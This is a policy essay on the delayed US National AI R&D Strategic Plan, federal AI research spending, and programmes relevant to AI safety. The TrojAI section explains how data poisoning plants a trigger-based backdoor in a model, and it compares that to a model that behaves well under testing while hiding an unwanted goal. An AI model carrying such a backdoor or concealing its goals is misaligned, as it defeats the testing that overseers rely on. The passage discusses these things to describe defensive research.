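By early December 2026, the White House had still not published the new edition, which was legally due more than six months earlier. The 2023 update was also late, but by less. In late June 2026, the newest item in NITRD's list of AI documents was still the collection of comments from 2025.

The drafting has also taken unusually long. The government published its 2019 update about eight months after public comments closed, but by December 2026, 18 months had passed since the 2025 comment deadline. The administration had asked for research priorities for the next three to five years, so half of a three-year period had already passed.

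Other parts of the Action Plan have moved faster. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by a Washington research institute, found that as of 27 August the administration had publicly completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations, partly implemented 54 and begun work on nine. The audit could not verify progress on the other 33. It found most progress where an agency could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. Publishing a research plan is that kind of task, so the problems with construction or foreign negotiation that have slowed other recommendations do not explain this delay.

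OSTP did complete a different strategy that Congress requires, the *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (White House, 2026), dated August 2026, which sets out how federal research should support national security. Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the strategy names 15 critical technology areas, including AI and autonomy. The 12 AI subfields on the list include adversarial robustness, as well as interpretability and control. The administration has therefore kept the Action Plan's safety topics among its priorities, but in a document about security competition.

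The 2023 update, including its warning about existential risk, is still the latest version of the plan. Agencies have some reason to give it less weight, since the administration has announced that it will replace the update. The Action Plan provides more recent guidance on interpretability, control and robustness, but it leaves open whether the next Strategy 4 will discuss long-term risk.

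## Did federal money follow the safety strategy?

Federal spending on AI research has more than tripled since 2015, although agencies have changed what they count. The government does not publish how much of this spending goes to Strategy 4. The best evidence therefore comes from individual programmes, and the best-known of these study attacks on AI systems rather than long-term safety.

### From a priority to a grant

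Each year, the directors of OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget issue a memo on research priorities, a step between the plan and the agencies' budget requests. Congress later provides the money, mostly through nine of its twelve regular spending bills, according to the Congressional Research Service. Each agency then publishes calls for proposals.

A strategy takes a long time to affect federal budgets. A timeline in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows NIST spending its 2026 money while waiting for Congress to settle the 2027 budget and preparing its request for 2028. The 2028 fiscal year begins in October 2027, more than 14 months after the White House issued the priorities memo for it. On the same schedule, the plan's update, published in May 2023, could first have influenced the budget for the year beginning in October 2024. Agencies can act sooner only by redirecting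 money they already have.

An appropriation doesn't guarantee a grant either. At a July 2026 hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants and large gaps between planned and actual spending. He replied that he did not know the details (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). OSTP also has few people to follow a priority through all these stages. Its 2027 budget request is just under $8 million, with 33 staff positions (House Science Committee, 2026).

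### How much the government spends on AI research

The 2016 plan put unclassified federal spending on AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015, but agencies had no common method for counting it. Executive Order 13859 required one in 2019. NITRD then created a spending category for research that is mainly about AI and began asking agencies to estimate how much of their work in other categories, such as robotics and cybersecurity, involves AI. The annual total adds those estimates to the spending in the new category.

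| Fiscal year | AI research, $ million | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 1,100 | Estimate in the 2016 plan |
| 2023 | 3,207 | Actual |
| 2024 | 3,013 | First figure, after Congress had set budgets |
| 2024 | 3,911 | Actual, published in 2026 |
| 2025 | 3,316 | Request |
| 2025 | 4,191 | Estimate, published in 2026 |
| 2026 | 2,823 | Request |

The two figures for 2024 differ by about $900 million, more than most year-to-year changes in the table. The National Science and Technology Council explains in its latest budget supplement that actual spending tends to exceed requests in high-priority fields because agencies receive and fund more proposals. Comparing one year's request with another year's actual spending is therefore misleading.

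The totals also include a lot of research that is mainly about something else. In 2024 the National Institutes of Health reported $980 million of AI work in other categories, a quarter of the federal total. Over half of that work was in large-scale data management. It is also unclear how much military research the totals cover. NITRD describes its figures as "nondefense", but Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* lists $314 million for DARPA and $233 million for the rest of the Defense Department in the main AI category for 2025.

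The 2026 request looks like a cut of about a third from the 2025 estimate, but the administration protected AI compared with other computing research. It asked for 25% less for the NSF's main AI category and 57% less for the NSF's computing research as a whole. Zhang (2025), in *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science*, reports that the request would add AI money in many NSF directorates while cutting their overall budgets by 40% to 75%. The supplement doesn't include Congress's final decision on 2026 spending.

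### Why the safety share is unknown

NITRD's tables divide AI spending only by agency and technical category, although NITRD says its accounting "aligns" the spending with the strategies in the 2019 update. The latest supplement describes six areas of AI research that closely resemble the plan's strategies, including one on the security and resilience of AI systems, but gives no dollar figure for any of them.

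Analysts cannot calculate the safety share from the categories. Suppose an agency spends $2 million on a surgical robot that recognises unfamiliar situations and hands control back to the surgeon. The project belongs to robotics, but it also serves human-AI collaboration and safety. An analyst could reasonably count all, some or none of the $2 million as safety research. Across thousands of grants, the choice of counting rule could change the estimated share by a large multiple.

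The main AI category has a similar problem. NITRD's examples for it include security problems unique to AI, such as the "ability to exploit flaws in an AI system's goals". This is close to specification gaming, but the tables combine its funding with funding for machine vision, language processing and specialised chips.

The one outside estimate comes from Jason Matheny, who co-chaired the task force that wrote the 2016 plan and later founded a research centre on security and technology. *The 3 major security threats to AI* (Strout, 2019) reports him saying that less than 1% of the money going into AI development addressed AI's security vulnerabilities. The article gives no method for the estimate, which is not specific to federal money. There is no good reason to assume that the same proportion applies to federal spending, 1% of which would be $39 million in 2024. The estimate also concerns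 security, so it is weak evidence about spending on long-term safety.

### Programmes on attacks against AI

The 2019 update cited three new programmes as progress on Strategy 4. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, ran two of them, and DARPA ran the third.

TrojAI, short for Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, looked for hidden backdoors in trained models. An attacker might doctor a model's training data by adding a few photographs of stop signs that have a yellow sticker and are labelled as speed limit signs. The model would then recognise ordinary stop signs but mistake those with the sticker for speed limit signs. Researchers had to find out whether a finished model contained such a backdoor without knowing what would trigger it. NIST tested their detectors on collections of clean and compromised models and published the scores.

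SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems) supported privacy work on models that resist both model inversion and attempts to find out whether a model was trained on a particular person's record.

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme studied defences against inputs altered to fool a model. Its researchers released Armory, an open-source platform for testing defences against many kinds of attack. This was useful because developers often test a defence only against the attacks they had in mind when they designed it.

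All three programmes deal with human attackers, whereas the long-term safety passage was about software that changes itself. TrojAI comes closest to that concern, because a model with a backdoor behaves well under testing and badly later, as a system might if it had learned to hide an unwanted goal. But TrojAI's evaluators knew the correct answers because they planted the backdoors themselves, and nobody has such answers for goals that a model develops during ordinary training.

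### Money closer to long-term safety

The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme is a better match for the plan's long-term concerns. The NSF launched it in early 2023 with philanthropic partners Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures and a planned budget of $20 million. It funds research on how to establish with high confidence that a system built on machine learning is safe, including in conditions absent from its training. The first awards, in late 2023, totalled about $10.9 million.

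This work resembles the 2016 plan's requests for verification and assurance more than its request for values that survive self-modification. The sum was also small. The full $20 million, some of which was private money, equals about 0.3% of federal AI research spending in 2023 and 2024 combined.

Other relevant grants probably exist within larger programmes. NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* sorts agencies' AI research by strategy, so officials can evidently classify their work this way. Adding a dollar figure to each entry would give at least a rough total for safety spending, although agencies would still have to decide how to count projects that serve several strategies.

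### Did the plan cause any of this spending?

To judge whether the plan influenced a programme, it helps to ask whether the programme began after the plan, whether its call for proposals cites the plan, and whether it would probably have existed anyway.

The three attack programmes pass the first test only for the 2016 plan. IARPA announced TrojAI and SAILS in December 2018, and DARPA announced GARD in February 2019, so the update published in June 2019 could not have prompted them. The update cites the programmes, which shows that its drafters knew about them but not that the programmes' managers had relied on the plan.

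All three would probably have existed without it. Researchers had been publishing attacks on image classifiers for several years, and military and intelligence agencies had reason to worry about them. Matheny was running IARPA when he helped write the 2016 plan, so the plan and the later IARPA programmes may both reflect the interests of the same officials.

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems also began after the 2016 plan but before the 2023 update. Open Philanthropy was already a major funder of research on AI risk, and its involvement could also explain why the programme began. Still, the plan may have made the proposal easier to defend inside the NSF, since officials could point out that safety had been a national research priority under two presidents.

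Sceptics can also argue that the plan mainly records what agencies already do. Agency officials survey their own programmes, write the plan, and later list those programmes as progress. NITRD describes agencies as investing from their own "mission perspectives, consistent with" the national strategy, which would be true even if no agency had changed its decisions.

The best defense of the plan is that it led to lasting institutions, including the National Science and Technology Council's three coordinating groups for AI. Officials designed the AI spending category partly around the 2019 strategies, and agencies could cite a shared list of priorities in their budget requests. Without these arrangements, federal AI spending would be harder to estimate.

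This reply is persuasive for AI research as a whole but less so for safety. An agency that moved money from Strategy 4 to faster chips for AI would report the same total. Congress therefore cannot tell from the spending category whether agencies are neglecting safety.

### The 2027 and 2028 priorities memos

The two most recent priorities memos treat safety research very differently. In the first, dated September 2025 and covering fiscal year 2027, the White House (2025) asked agencies to emphasise "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", along with robustness against attacks. It also asked for better ways to evaluate AI. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* listed the same safety topics among the memo's key areas for AI research.

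The memo's wording had some effect on the May 2026 budget supplement, which repeats the phrase about interpretability, controllability and steerability almost unchanged when describing what agencies are funding. The supplement presents AI spending as support for the AI Action Plan and never mentions the National AI R&D Strategic Plan. The Action Plan has replaced the Strategic Plan as the reference point for budget requests, at least for now.

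*Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026) sets the priorities for fiscal year 2028 and omits all of these safety topics. The memo, issued on 21 July 2026, mostly treats AI as a tool for other sciences. It centres on the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Agencies are to fund scientific AI models, data sets and automated laboratories.

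In their memo, Kratsios and Vought say the Genesis Mission should avoid "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". This is a version of the plan's public-goods argument. AI companies fund some interpretability and control research, so the argument could justify leaving those subjects to them. But it would also support federal funding for safety work that companies neglect. Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to look for neglected problems by comparing their grants with a map of unsolved problems. An agency could use that exercise to make a case for long-term safety, though the memo doesn't require this.

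Federal funding is moving in the same direction as the 2028 memo. According to Kovac, Kratsios told Congress in July 2026 that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, while the government pledged $5 billion for AI in science. The pledge covers research awards, data sets and facilities, and draws on the budgets of the NSF, NASA and other agencies. The administration's April budget proposal also included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers (Buntz, 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*). Neither sum is for making AI safer, though safety researchers might use some of the equipment.

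### AI Forge

The government has nevertheless started one programme, AI Forge, devoted to interpretability, control and robustness. The White House proposed it in the 2025 AI Action Plan, with DARPA in the lead and support from the NSF and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025). DARPA (2026) quotes the Action Plan's instruction in its report on the research problems it wants solved, so the citation test clearly links AI Forge to the Action Plan rather than the Strategic Plan.

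DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the workshop produced a list of 15 research challenges, published on 1 June. Most of the announcement is about making AI dependable for national security. But one goal of the control research is "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems", which is closer to the long-term safety passage than anything in TrojAI, SAILS or GARD.

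DARPA also sought applicants among people who study long-term risk. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, and encouraged universities to respond. The programme received nearly 130 responses, according to its main page, DARPA's *AI Forge*.

DARPA's notice to universities described projects costing $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the programme's application site, gives a first-round budget cap of $1.5 million, apparently per project. In August 2026 the site listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

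DARPA does not list a total budget on the programme's page. If it made ten awards of $1.5 million each, they would cost $15 million, or about 0.4% of federal AI research spending in 2024. DARPA plans to revisit the challenges every six months, so later rounds could raise the total considerably.

The rules allow only US universities and military academies to lead a project, which excludes independent nonprofits such as MIRI. A twelve-month project may be long enough to build and test a monitor for an existing model, but it leaves very little time to develop a theory of how a system's values could survive changes to its own software, which was the most ambitious request in the 2016 plan.
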